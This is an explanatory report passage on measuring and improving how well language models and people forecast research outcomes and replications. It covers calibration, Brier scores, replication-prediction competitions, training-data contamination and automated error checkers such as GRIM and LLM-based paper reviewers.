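Training on outcomes can improve judgement without producing a usable probability. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model on more than 10,000 pairs of machine learning ideas to predict which idea in each pair would do better on a benchmark. It chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But the training rewarded only correct choices, so the model picks an idea without giving a probability.

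This method needs a model whose weights the developer can change, a lot of computing power and, above all, many outcomes. Biology databases can supply tens of thousands of outcomes, but Chakravorti and colleagues had only 402 from replications of social science claims.

### The EDB-Bio test

Igoe and colleagues built EDB-Bio, a large set of biology questions, to measure how well language models weigh evidence and whether training makes them better at it. Each question gives a hypothesis and up to 16 short summaries of related experiments. The model states the probability that another experiment, whose result it cannot see, supports the hypothesis. One question asks whether the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in one cancer cell line. The evidence includes one experiment where the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cells and another where the drug raised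 it by a similar amount in skin cells. The hidden result supported the hypothesis.

The episodes cover three domains: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. The training set has 96,000 episodes, 32,000 per domain, and the main test set has 6,000 more. The researchers chose the episodes so that half the hypotheses are true. Always answering 0.5 earns a Brier score of 0.25.

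The researchers trained three versions of Ibis0, starting from Qwen3. Two write a probability as text, one of them after writing out its reasoning. Their training reward was 1 minus the squared gap between that probability and the outcome. The third, the classifier, outputs a number directly and was trained with a logarithmic proper scoring rule instead. In the table, the calibration gap is the average distance between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The last column shows the Brier score after the researchers adjusted each model's probabilities using known outcomes.

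| System | Brier score | Calibration gap | AUROC | Brier score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.500 | – |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 | 0.192 |
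| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 | 0.171 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well. Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% of the time. But both models' probabilities were so far off that assigning every hypothesis the same probability gave a better Brier score. The Ibis0 classifier, built on a much smaller model, ranked hypotheses better and had a better Brier score than either model.

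The large models may have scored poorly partly because the researchers balanced the test between positives and negatives. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the gene measurements count as positive, so a model whose answers reflected similar rates would give probabilities that were too low for the test. Opus 5's results fit this explanation. Its Brier score was 0.202 on genetic variants, where the source catalogue consists mostly of positive findings. That is better than the constant guess, while its scores on the other two domains were 0.338 and 0.292. Telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse, so the base rate is probably not the whole explanation.

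Ibis0 also had the advantage of training on the same kind of question. Some hidden test results appeared as evidence in its training data, including 53% of those on genetic variants, but removing them changed the Ibis0 models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005. A simple statistical model given only the numbers in the drug experiments, without the names of any drugs, genes or cells, had a Brier score of 0.221 on that domain, compared with 0.206 for the Ibis0 classifier and 0.338 for Opus 5. Even after adjustment, Opus 5 scored 0.223, slightly worse than the simple model. Buyers should ask for a baseline like this before paying for a language model.

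The researchers ran the main tests of the two commercial models in July 2026. Other models have since appeared, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which the team used as research assistants but did not test. These newer models may well do better, but a stronger model isn't necessarily better calibrated, so each needs its own test.

### Over-reaction and order effects

Igoe and colleagues also revealed the evidence one summary at a time to see how far each summary moved a model's probability. Every model over-reacted on average. The worst was Qwen3 without reasoning, whose changes in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. When a model that over-reacts this much moves from 0.50 to 0.80, the evidence justifies a move to only about 0.54. Some of the measured over-reaction in models that write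 their answers is random variation between runs.

Ibis0 without reasoning came closest to changing its confidence scores by the right amount. The classifier had the best Brier score, but its changes were more than twice as large as they should have been. A model can therefore have a good Brier score and still handle individual pieces of evidence poorly, which matters if a user plans to add a new study to the record and watch the confidence score change.

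The order of the evidence also mattered. The researchers put one strong piece of evidence in different positions among nine unimportant ones. The classifier gave the strong piece more weight when it came first, enough to raise a score of 0.50 to 0.56. Opus 5 gave it slightly less weight when it came first, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect.

Another test paired a supporting result with an equal and opposite one. The effect of the pair should equal the sum of the two separate effects. GPT-5.6 Sol came very close, but the classifier's average error was large enough to move a score from 0.50 to 0.72. Presenting the evidence in several orders and averaging the scores would reduce the order effect, but not this inconsistency.

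Good probabilities can also help a researcher choose what to check next. The team used the classifier to calculate which experiment would reduce its uncertainty most, and the first experiment chosen this way yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the one the best commercial model picked. However, the same classifier also measured the information gained, which favours the method that used it to choose. The method moved belief towards the right answer only slightly faster than asking Opus 5 to choose.

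### Recalibrating with known outcomes

If a model ranks claims well but its numbers are off, a developer can leave the model alone and correct the numbers. A common method is Platt scaling, which applies one formula to every score:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Changing b moves all the scores up or down. The scores spread out if a is above 1 and move closer together if it is below 1. The developer finds the a and b that best fit a set of claims with known outcomes. As long as a is positive, the ranking of the claims cannot change.

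In the example with ten claims, the best fit is a = 1 and b = −0.98, which multiplies the odds by 0.375. A score of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.375 gives 1.5 to 1, which is a score of 0.6. Similarly, a score of 0.4 becomes 0.2. If the software later gives a new claim 0.6, the corrected score is 0.36.

Nobody could have known that the scores were too high without outcomes, because a score of 0.8 looks the same whether 80% or 60% of such claims replicate. Ten outcomes are far too few to fit a reliable correction. Three successes out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the correction could reflect only chance. With 60 successes out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The developer should also test the correction on claims that weren't used to fit it. Igoe and colleagues split each domain in half, fitted the formula on one half and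 applied it to the other.

In their results, a correction lowered Opus 5's Brier score from 0.277 to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.288 to 0.206, while their AUROCs barely changed. The classifier still scored better, at 0.171, because rescaling can't improve a model's ranking.

### When the field changes

A correction fitted in one field may fail in another. Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two of their domains and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration error over untrained Qwen3 that training on all three domains had produced, but almost none of the improvement in resolution. Its probabilities were on a sensible scale, but training on two domains had done little to help it tell true hypotheses from false ones in the third. In two of the three cases, its Brier score was worse than 0.25.

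In the latest round of the Center for Open Science's replicability competition, by contrast, ranking was more reliable than calibration. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that the claims changed from general social science to health behaviour, and the share that replicated fell from 55% to 46%. Of the fifth of claims with the highest scores, 61% replicated, compared with 29% of the lowest fifth. But claims with very high scores replicated much less often than those scores implied. The round had only 41 claims, so the pattern is tentative.

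The base rate may explain much of the difference. EDB-Bio has a base rate of 50% in every domain, and Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why calibration carried over. In the competition, the base rate changed, and teams that had trained on earlier rounds may have expected too many successes. But that can't be the only cause, because scores that were all nine percentage points too high would add only about 0.008 (0.09²) to the Brier score.

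A developer who knows the new base rate can adjust each score by multiplying its odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. For example, a score of 0.60 becomes 0.51 when the base rate falls from 55% to 46%. This adjustment assumes that the evidence means the same thing in both fields, which the developer can confirm only with outcomes from the new field.

### What to show the user

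Besides the named test and the base rate, the official deciding about the text-message scheme should see a range and the kind of claim on which the developer tested the system. Suppose the test included 50 similar claims with scores near 0.60, and 30 of them replicated. The display could look like this:

| Item | What the official sees |
|---|---|
| Score | 60% chance that a new, large study would find a significant gain in the same direction |
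| Range | 46% to 73%, based on 50 earlier claims with similar scores |
| Base rate | 49% of comparable claims replicate |
| Tested on | Education trials with a reported effect size and p-value |

The range expresses uncertainty about how often claims with this score replicate. It should come from tested claims, because the spread of a model's repeated answers shows only how consistent the model is. Here the range includes the base rate, so the official can't be confident that this claim is any stronger than a typical one. Reporting only the 0.60 would have hidden that. If the ministry wants to act only on scores above a threshold, it should consider the range when choosing that threshold.

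When a claim lies outside the domain on which the developer tested the system, the display should read "no score" and give the reason, such as a new field, a qualitative study, a claim of no effect, or a record that lacks a number the model needs. Some statistical models already withhold forecasts they can't support. Rhaister, which predicts how drugs change gene activity, gives a forecast only if its data include the gene under a compatible treatment, and it left 12% to 15% of the drug questions unanswered in Igoe and colleagues' test. The system should not fill such gaps with 0.50, because users would read that as a forecast that the claim has an even chance.

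## Testing scores against replication results

A developer can test a system's confidence scores by having it score claims that other researchers have tested or are about to test in replication studies, then comparing the scores with the results. SCORE's three machine systems could not distinguish the claims that replicated from those that did not. Groups of people did better, but the test was small. In a public competition that ended in 2026, newer automated systems sorted claims into stronger and weaker groups, but their highest scores were too high.

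### What a fair test requires

Suppose a vendor tells the education ministry that its software predicts replications with 80% accuracy. If 80% of the claims in the vendor's test replicated, software that predicted success every time would be just as accurate. The vendor could also have chosen the claims, or the definition of success, after seeing the results. Tyner and colleagues found that the definition alone can change the success rate a great deal. A developer should therefore fix both the claims and the definition before the system scores anything.

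The system's scores should also be compared with baselines. The easiest to beat is a constant guess, such as 0.5 for every claim. A harder one is a formula that uses only the p-value. Vu and Faridani tested theirs on 70 replicated studies and got a Brier score of 0.216, against 0.220 for prediction markets on the same studies. The formula did better in economics (0.188 against 0.226), the markets did better on social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (0.190 against 0.217), and the two tied at 0.243 in psychology. With so few studies, these differences could be due to chance. But the formula is almost free to run, and an AI system that reads the whole paper ought to beat it. The ministry should also test how well people score the same claims, because it could hire a panel instead of buying software.

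A small test can easily mislead. Imagine a perfectly calibrated system that assigns a probability of 0.65 to half of all claims and 0.35 to the other half. Its long-run Brier score is 0.2275, which is better than the 0.25 from always guessing 0.5. The table shows how the system might do in tests of different sizes.

| Claims in the test | Where its Brier score would usually fall | Chance that it does worse than a constant guess |
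|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.18 to 0.27 | about 15% |
| 130 | 0.20 to 0.25 | about 3% |
| 320 | 0.21 to 0.24 | under 1% |

A useless system can look good in a small test for the same reason, especially if its developer tries several versions and reports the best.

The test should also cover a second field, where the replication rate may differ and the warning signs the system has learned, such as a small sample, may matter less.

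### Outcomes that the model has already seen

A language model's training text can include reports of the replications that a developer later uses to test it. Researchers call this contamination, and it can give a model with no skill a good score. If such a model had memorised the outcomes for a quarter of the claims, and scored those 0.95 or 0.05 and the rest 0.5, its Brier score would be 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05², or 0.188. That beats the 0.20 that the Center for Open Science has set as its target for useful systems.

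Replication outcomes that a model has not seen in training are now harder to find. When Chakravorti and colleagues ran their markets in April 2023, they could use 30 unpublished SCORE outcomes. SCORE's results have been public since April 2026, so newer models may have trained on them. A vendor who quotes accuracy on SCORE claims, or on the psychology replications published in 2015, should have to show that the model's training ended before the outcomes were published. Telling the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is not enough. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), which tests language models on economic statistics before their release, cites earlier research in which such instructions only partly suppressed models' knowledge of later facts.

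Another check compares a model's accuracy on papers published before and after its training data ends. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) did this with a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023. Accuracy was highest on papers from 2024, so memorization probably doesn't explain the model's success. But researchers often circulate drafts long before publication, so a 2024 paper's results could have been online in 2022.

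The comparison also has to be made within one model. In *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), a study of financial forecasts, pooling several models made forecasts from inside the training period look far more accurate than those from outside it. Most of that gap arose because the two groups of forecasts came from different models, whose basic accuracy differed by up to 30 percentage points. Within individual models, the gap ranged from −0.6 to 4.7 points.

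The safest design is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, organised with several universities and research bodies, will do this. Entrants will receive the analysis plans of social science trials that are still running and forecast each result. The organisers plan to open the contest in December 2026, close entries in March 2027 and score the forecasts as the trials finish during 2027. They will drop any trial whose results are shared before the deadline. The pilot has $500,000 in prizes. Because it will test forecasts of new trials, a system that does well may still not be good at spotting which published findings are flukes.

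### SCORE's machine forecasts

Before SCORE reported, several teams had published evidence that software could use a paper's statistics, its authors and journal, or its wording to predict whether it would replicate. Chakravorti and colleagues describe one text-based model that estimated replication probabilities for more than 14,000 psychology articles, but few of those articles had a replication to check the estimate against. Replication outcomes were scarce in general. Of the 402 that Chakravorti's team used to train its traders, 313 came from five projects.

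SCORE funded three teams to build automated systems. Sarah Rajtmajer's team at Pennsylvania State University built Synthetic Markets, in which software traders bet on claims. The University of Southern California built MACROSCORE, and the company TwoSix Technologies built A+. The teams' other methods included models based on paper features that a person can inspect, reasoning over a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), and software that breaks a paper's text into the steps of an argument.

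The markets are the easiest to follow step by step. In the version that Chakravorti and colleagues describe, each trader buys only when a new claim's features are close enough to those of the past replication it represents. A standard formula turns the purchases into a price between 0 and 1:

price = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/b))

Here d is the number of "will replicate" contracts sold minus the number of "will not replicate" contracts sold, and b sets how slowly the price moves. If b is 100 and traders have bought 40 more contracts for replication than against it, the price is 0.60. During training, traders that make money survive and produce slightly altered copies of themselves, while the others drop out. The developers also have to tune how close a claim must be for a trader to trade on it. If the threshold is too strict, no trader trades, and if it is too loose, they all trade on every claim and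 the market can't tell one claim from another.

Rajtmajer and colleagues report that the teams designed all three systems to predict how human experts would rate a claim's replicability. This was practical because SCORE had expert ratings for thousands of claims but replication outcomes for only a few. However, it limited what the systems could learn, since even a system that predicted the ratings perfectly would repeat the experts' mistakes. The three systems matched the general spread of the experts' ratings only modestly well, and they failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

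Andrew Tyner, who led the replication study, told The New York Times that the machine predictions were "still not that impressive," though he thought they might have some value. The result is good evidence against those three designs but weaker evidence about current language models, since SCORE began in 2019.

### How well people forecast replications

Two other SCORE teams asked people to predict whether claims would replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) describes their forecasts for 3,000 papers. The repliCATS project, led from the University of Melbourne, had groups discuss claims in a structured format and then combined the members' forecasts mathematically. Replication Markets paid people for accurate answers in surveys and also ran prediction markets, where it used the final price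 as the forecast.

Both methods had a median AUROC of 0.76, so a claim that replicated usually got a higher forecast than one that failed. Replication Markets correctly classified claims as "will replicate" or "won't" a median of 73% of the time, and repliCATS 68%. The Center for Open Science's press release gave higher figures of 76% and 78%, using the best-performing measure for each method. These match the top of the range for Replication Markets (68% to 76%) and for repliCATS (59% to 78%), although the release seems to have swapped the two figures. Choosing the best of several measures after seeing the outcomes nearly always makes a forecaster look more accurate than it is.

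The bigger problem is that Mody and colleagues had only 37 replications to check the forecasts against. Getting 27 of 37 right (73%) is compatible with a true accuracy of about 57% to 85%. The test therefore can't show which method is better, or that either would beat a good p-value formula.

People also tend to be too optimistic. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to predict whether classic findings in social psychology and decision making would replicate. Teams at the University of Hong Kong were repeating the experiments, and forecasters could read the original articles and the replication plans. In two rounds, 64 and then 50 people traded with $50 each. Market prices implied that 70% of the findings would replicate, and 57% did. A survey of the same forecasters was closer,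 at 65%.

However, the survey was worse at distinguishing findings that replicated from those that didn't. Its answers had a correlation of 0.26 with the outcomes, compared with 0.43 for market prices. Both figures are very uncertain with 28 studies, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. Eight of the 28 also had a complicated definition of success involving more than one test. But the optimism fits earlier work. Other researchers pooled previous replication markets and found an average overestimate of 14 percentage points and a correlation of 0.58. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that forecasts should complement replications rather than replace them.

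Predicting replication may take less expertise than one would expect. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology doctorate predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate and were right 59% of the time. Telling them how strong the original evidence was raised this to 67%, about the same as repliCATS, though on different claims. A vendor's system with 65% accuracy may therefore be no better than a layperson who has been given that information.

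### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The largest test of newer automated systems is the competition that the Center for Open Science ran in three rounds from 2025 to 2026. Teams could use any automated method. The organisers gave them past replication outcomes to learn from, then a set of claims to score from 0 to 1. Each team could submit up to three sets of scores, and the best one counted.

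| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of the claims | SCORE | SCORE | Health behaviour project |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, highest-scored fifth | 4 points above the lowest fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, lowest-scored fifth | – | 33% | 29% |

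In the first round, the teams' scores failed to predict which claims would replicate. SCORE's outcomes were still unpublished, so no model could have memorised them. Every team beat random scores, which would average a Brier score of about 0.33. But every team did worse than giving every claim a score of 0.5, which the Center for Open Science remarked is much cheaper than building an AI system. Claims replicated about 50% of the time whether a team scored them at 0.2 or 0.8.

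For the second round, the organisers released the outcomes of the first 132 claims as extra training data. All 15 teams, eight of which had also entered the first round, then beat 0.25 with their best set of scores. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the extra data, better models, more capable entrants, or the fact that the new claims came from the same programme as the extra data.

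The scores of claims that replicated and claims that failed still overlapped a great deal. The Center for Open Science reports that scores were centred near 0.6 for claims that replicated and on 0.5 for those that failed. More of the very lowest-scoring claims replicated than their scores implied, and fewer of the very highest-scoring claims did.

The next table compares the teams with the human forecasters. The competition figures are medians from the Center for Open Science's preprint on the first two rounds.

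| Forecasters | Claims tested | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, round 1 | 132 | 0.53 | 51% |
| Competition, round 2 | 130 | 0.66 | 63% |
| repliCATS (Mody and colleagues) | 37 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Replication Markets (Mody and colleagues) | 37 | 0.76 | 73% |

The typical automated system still did worse than the people, although the two were tested on different sets of claims. The top models of the second round did better and, according to the preprint, matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on which are compared. The choice of system therefore matters a lot for a buyer, and an average result for "AI" is a poor guide to any one product.

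Even a system near the organisers' target of 0.20 would make many mistakes. For example, a perfectly calibrated system that gave half the claims a 72% chance of replicating and the other half a 28% chance would score about 0.20, and 28% of the claims it rated likely to replicate would fail.

### Why the third round went worse

In the last round, teams scored 46 claims from the Replicability Project: Health Behavior, 41 of which had finished replications. Just over half the teams beat 0.25, and some did very badly. The Center for Open Science thinks weaker calibration, especially among the highest scores, probably mattered more than the slight decline in ranking.

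The organisers suggest three explanations: teams had trained on rounds with a higher replication rate, the claims came from a different project, and 41 claims are too few for firm conclusions about calibration.

The higher replication rate in training can explain only a little of the poor scores, because a team that expected the same rate again would have added less than 0.01 to its Brier score. That could push a team above 0.25, but the worst teams must have been confident and wrong about particular claims.

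The fall in the replication rate may be due to chance. If 55% of health behaviour claims replicate in the long run, a sample of 41 would quite often contain only 19 successes, the number seen here. The figures for the top and bottom fifths are also uncertain, because a fifth of 41 is only about eight claims. The organisers combined the results of 15 teams, but all the teams scored the same claims, so a few surprising replications could have changed the 61% figure substantially.

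A team in this position should not correct its system based on round 3 alone, because lowering every score to fit a 46% replication rate would be a mistake if the next batch of claims replicates at 55%. It would do better to collect a few hundred outcomes from the new field, or to report its scores there as a ranking without probabilities. The Center for Open Science promised a fuller analysis of the competition for autumn 2026 but had not published it by early December.

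### Markets that mix people and software

If people and software make different mistakes, combining them might be more accurate than either alone. Chakravorti and colleagues tested this on their 30 SCORE claims by having 97 researchers trade in 12-hour markets. Each claim had one market with only software traders and another with both software and people. The 15 claims in economics, sociology and psychology also had a market with only people.

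The mixed markets matched or beat the software in most fields, but the software was a weak baseline. A club of researchers pointed this out in a critical review, written with the help of AI models and posted in July 2026 on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints. They noted that the software-only market predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, with every price between about 0.62 and 0.76. Seventeen claims did replicate, so that market was right on 17, while the mixed market was right on 16.

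Brier scores calculated from the published prices support the same conclusion. Over the 30 claims, the software-only market scores 0.249 and the mixed market 0.246, so neither is meaningfully better than a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25. On the 15 claims with all three kinds of market, the human-only market did best at 0.244, compared with 0.258 for the mixed market and 0.262 for the software-only market.

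In pairs of one claim that replicated and one that failed, the software gave the replicated claim the higher price 62% of the time. The mixed market did so 65% of the time. With only 30 claims, random guessing would often do as well.

One number in the comparison with people looks wrong. For a sociology claim that replicated, the paper lists a human price of 0.23 but also lists the human prediction as "replicated". If the price should have been 0.77, the human market's average error in sociology would fall from 0.536 to 0.428. The mixed market's error is 0.424, so the claimed advantage of mixing would almost disappear in that field. The people's overall Brier score would improve to 0.208.

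PREreview's reviewers also point out that the attendance figures for the six events add up to 214, so many of the 97 researchers must have traded in more than one. Some may have bet outside their own discipline, which would make them less expert than the design suggests. In a survey afterwards, most traders said they relied on their existing beliefs about whether a claim would replicate. A few said they followed price movements, and others had no clear strategy. Traders who follow the price add no information of their own, and in a mixed market they could end up copying the software.

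Mixed markets could still work. Stronger software, such as one of the better systems from round 2 of the competition, might add information that people miss, but nobody has yet tested that on enough claims.

### Ranking claims and deciding on single ones

These results support using scores to decide which claims to check first. Suppose a ministry relies on 100 published findings, can afford to replicate 20, and wants to find the ones that won't hold up. At round 2's rates, replicating 20 at random would turn up about 9 failures, while replicating the 20 with the lowest scores would turn up about 13. At round 3's rates, the numbers would be about 11 and 14. That is a worthwhile gain from software that costs little to run, and a wrong score does limited damage because a replication follows. The ministry should still try the p-value formula first, since it might do just as well.

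The case for acting on a single claim's score is much weaker. In round 2, 22% of the claims in the highest-scored fifth failed to replicate, and in round 3, 39% did. If a ministry cancelled every scheme whose evidence scored in the lowest fifth, around three in ten of the findings it rejected would have replicated. These figures are averages over each team's best set of scores, chosen after the outcomes were known, so a system bought today could easily do worse.

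Some of those apparent errors will come from the test rather than the scores, because a single replication often can't settle whether a finding holds, as López-Nicolás found. But nobody can tell which errors those are, so knowing this doesn't help an official who has to act on one score.

Before anyone relies on a score alone to fund or reject a scheme, the score's developer should show Brier scores well below 0.20 on several hundred unseen claims, including a few hundred from the field in question, and show that high scores are as reliable as middling ones. The competition's only test in a second field had 41 claims. Chakravorti and colleagues tested only five education claims, and both the software and the mixed market got three right by predicting that all five would replicate. A low score would give the official with the text-message trial a good reason to ask for a pilot in a few schools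 before paying for the whole scheme, but a high score would not justify skipping the pilot.

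## Checking papers for errors in text, numbers and data

Software can look for specific errors in a paper, as well as forecast whether its claims will replicate. Simple arithmetic can show that a reported average is impossible, a language model can read the text for mistakes, and an AI agent (a model that can write and run code) can redo the analysis on the original data. In recent tests, the best text checkers found most of the errors researchers already knew about. All three methods also raise false alarms, so somebody has to confirm each flag before acting on it.

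### How finding a fault differs from forecasting

A flag points to something already in the paper. Suppose the report of the text-message trial gives a total of 2,000 pupils followed, with 1,020 in the message group and 990 in the comparison group. The official can confirm with a calculator that the groups add up to 2,010. A confidence score of 0.60 is harder to check because it usually concerns a study that nobody has run yet. Even then, no single outcome can show that the score was wrong, since 40% of such claims should fail.

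It is harder to tell how the error affects the claim. Somebody may have mistyped 980, which would change nothing, or the researchers may have counted ten pupils in both groups. A paper with no errors can also still report a chance result. A builder should therefore store error flags in a separate field of the claim record, and let them lower the confidence score only if flagged claims have replicated less often than unflagged ones.

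Papers with serious errors can be cited widely before anyone notices the errors. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes an initiative that audits published trials. Its first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity. The flawed trials had been cited by 26 clinical guidelines, 94 systematic reviews and 514 articles.

Two figures describe how well a checker works. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of the errors that it flags. If a paper contains ten errors and the software raises eight flags, six of them right, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, while low recall means that a paper without flags may still contain many errors. A buyer should ask for both figures, because a vendor can raise either one by letting the other fall. For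 example, flagging only the most blatant errors raises precision but lowers recall.

Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires a list of every error in the paper. Researchers either plant errors themselves or collect papers whose errors came to light later. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) compares test sets of both kinds, including *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which has 713 papers with one planted error each, and SPOT, which has 91 real errors from 83 papers. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Sets of real errors contain only those that somebody has already found, so they may leave out the hardest to detect. Precision is also hard to measure on these sets, because a flagged error that isn't on the list could be a real one that nobody had noticed.

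### Arithmetic checks and the GRIM test

The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a reported average is possible. Suppose a paper says that 28 people answered a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and that their average was 5.19. Each answer is a whole number, so their total must be too. But 5.19 × 28 is 145.32. The nearest whole totals, 145 and 146, give averages of 5.18 and 5.21, so the reported average is impossible.

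But many questionnaires ask several questions about the same thing and average each person's answers. If 28 people each answered three questions, the average is calculated from 84 whole numbers, and a total of 436 gives 5.19. An average of 5.19 is also possible if there was only one question and one person skipped it.

| Answers behind the average | Nearest totals | Averages they give | Is 5.19 possible? |
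|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (28 people, one question) | 145 or 146 | 5.18 or 5.21 | No |
| 84 (28 people, three questions) | 435 or 436 | 5.18 or 5.19 | Yes |
| 27 (one of the 28 skipped the question) | 140 or 141 | 5.19 or 5.22 | Yes |

Possible averages lie 1/(people × questions) apart. With 28 answers, only 28 of every 100 two-decimal values can occur, so GRIM would catch about 72% of averages made up at random. With 84 answers it would catch about 16%, and with 100 or more it would catch none. It therefore can't check an average over the text-message trial's 2,000 pupils.

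Software that assumes one question per person will flag correct averages as errors, and many developers don't seem to know this. At a meeting on AI and research integrity in Montreal in September 2026, Hussey, Jung and Cummins asked at least five individuals or groups how their GRIM-based tools handle questionnaires with several questions (*Trustworthiness assessment tools must be trustworthy*, 2026). Most of them were unaware of the issue, and only one tool explicitly allowed for it.

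Hussey and colleagues did not name the tools or run them, so nobody knows how many false positives the tools produce. They also have tools of their own. Jung wrote a widely used package that runs the GRIM test, and he and Hussey maintain the GRIM checker that INSPECT-SR, a method for judging medical trials, recommends. Still, the original article on GRIM explained its limits, and some of these developers plan to apply their tools to hundreds or thousands of papers. A buyer can test a tool in a minute by giving it the 5.19 example twice, once with one question per person and once with three.

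Another common check recalculates p-values. Suppose a paper reports "t(28) = 2.00, p = .03", where t is the test result and 28 reflects the number of people. Recalculating gives a p-value of about .055, which is above the usual .05 threshold. But if the researchers tested for an effect in one direction only, the p-value halves to about .028, which rounds to the reported .03. The best-known program for this is statcheck. According to *Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review*, it depends heavily on papers reporting results in a particular format, which limits where it can be used.

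*Artificial Intelligence as a Safeguard for Clinical Scientific Integrity* compares programs like these with language models. Fixed rules are more reliable for narrow tasks such as checking arithmetic, but they can't take context into account. One way to combine the two is to have a language model find the number of people, the number of questions and the direction of the test, and leave the calculation to ordinary code. Each flag should state the assumptions behind it, for example "5.19 is impossible if 28 people each gave one whole-number answer." A person who knows the questionnaire had three questions can dismiss that flag at once.

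### Language models that read the whole paper

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to build a checker for mistakes that arithmetic checks can't find, such as a faulty proof or a sentence that contradicts a table. They ran it on 2,500 published AI papers for less than $0.50 each. One copy of the model lists objective mistakes. A second copy rechecks each item, removes those it classifies as false positives, and marks any mistake that could change the results or mislead a typical reader. The researchers told both copies to ignore matters of judgement such as originality, study design and writing quality.

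Some of the mistakes were easy to confirm. One paper reported running 500 steps of a procedure in the text but 1,000 in a table. Another gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs, when it is about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the right figure must have come from its training. In a third paper, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

To measure precision, the researchers reviewed all 316 flags on 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Each of these papers had at least one potentially serious flag, so precision could differ on other papers. To measure recall, they made three copies of each of five papers they had co-written and planted six mistakes in every copy. The checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes, doing best on mathematics (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

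The checker raised 4.66 flags per paper. At 83.2% precision, about 3.9 of those are right, and if those are 60% of all the mistakes, the average paper has about 6.5. This rough estimate assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones.

Many false positives came from converting the PDF to text. In one case the conversion lost a square root sign, so a correct formula containing 1/√n reached the model as 1/n. Another false positive came from unusual notation. The paper clearly defined Z as a set of probabilities, but other papers rarely use Z that way, and the checker flagged it as an error. A reader can usually dismiss conversion errors quickly by looking at the original PDF, but needs some knowledge of the subject to dismiss a false positive about notation.

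The checker was less reliable at judging which mistakes matter. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the human reviewers considered 86 potentially serious and the checker 76, but only 62 were the same mistakes. Someone who read only the flags the checker marked as serious would have missed 24 of the reviewers' 86. The reviewers also sometimes disagreed with one another about which mistakes were serious. The checker's suggested corrections need checking too. For 240 confirmed mistakes, it proposed 207 corrections, of which 157 (76%) were right, so it correctly fixed 65% of the mistakes.

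Overall ratings of AI reviews are a poor substitute for measuring whether the reviews catch errors. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-written reviews better than expert human ones by every measure they could construct, but a review can be better overall and still miss an error that invalidates the paper.

### Google's Paper Assistant Tool and Deep Review

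A model that reads a long paper once can miss mistakes because it has limited room to reason about each part. Running it many times finds more mistakes but gives the reader too many flags to check. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that lists ten possible issues per pass and has a 10% chance each time of catching a critical error. After ten passes, a person would have to check about 100 issues to find, on average, one critical error.

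The Paper Assistant Tool splits a paper into sections and gives the denser ones more computing time. Separate AI reviewers then examine each section with access to the whole paper. A final step merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch made-up papers or theorems.

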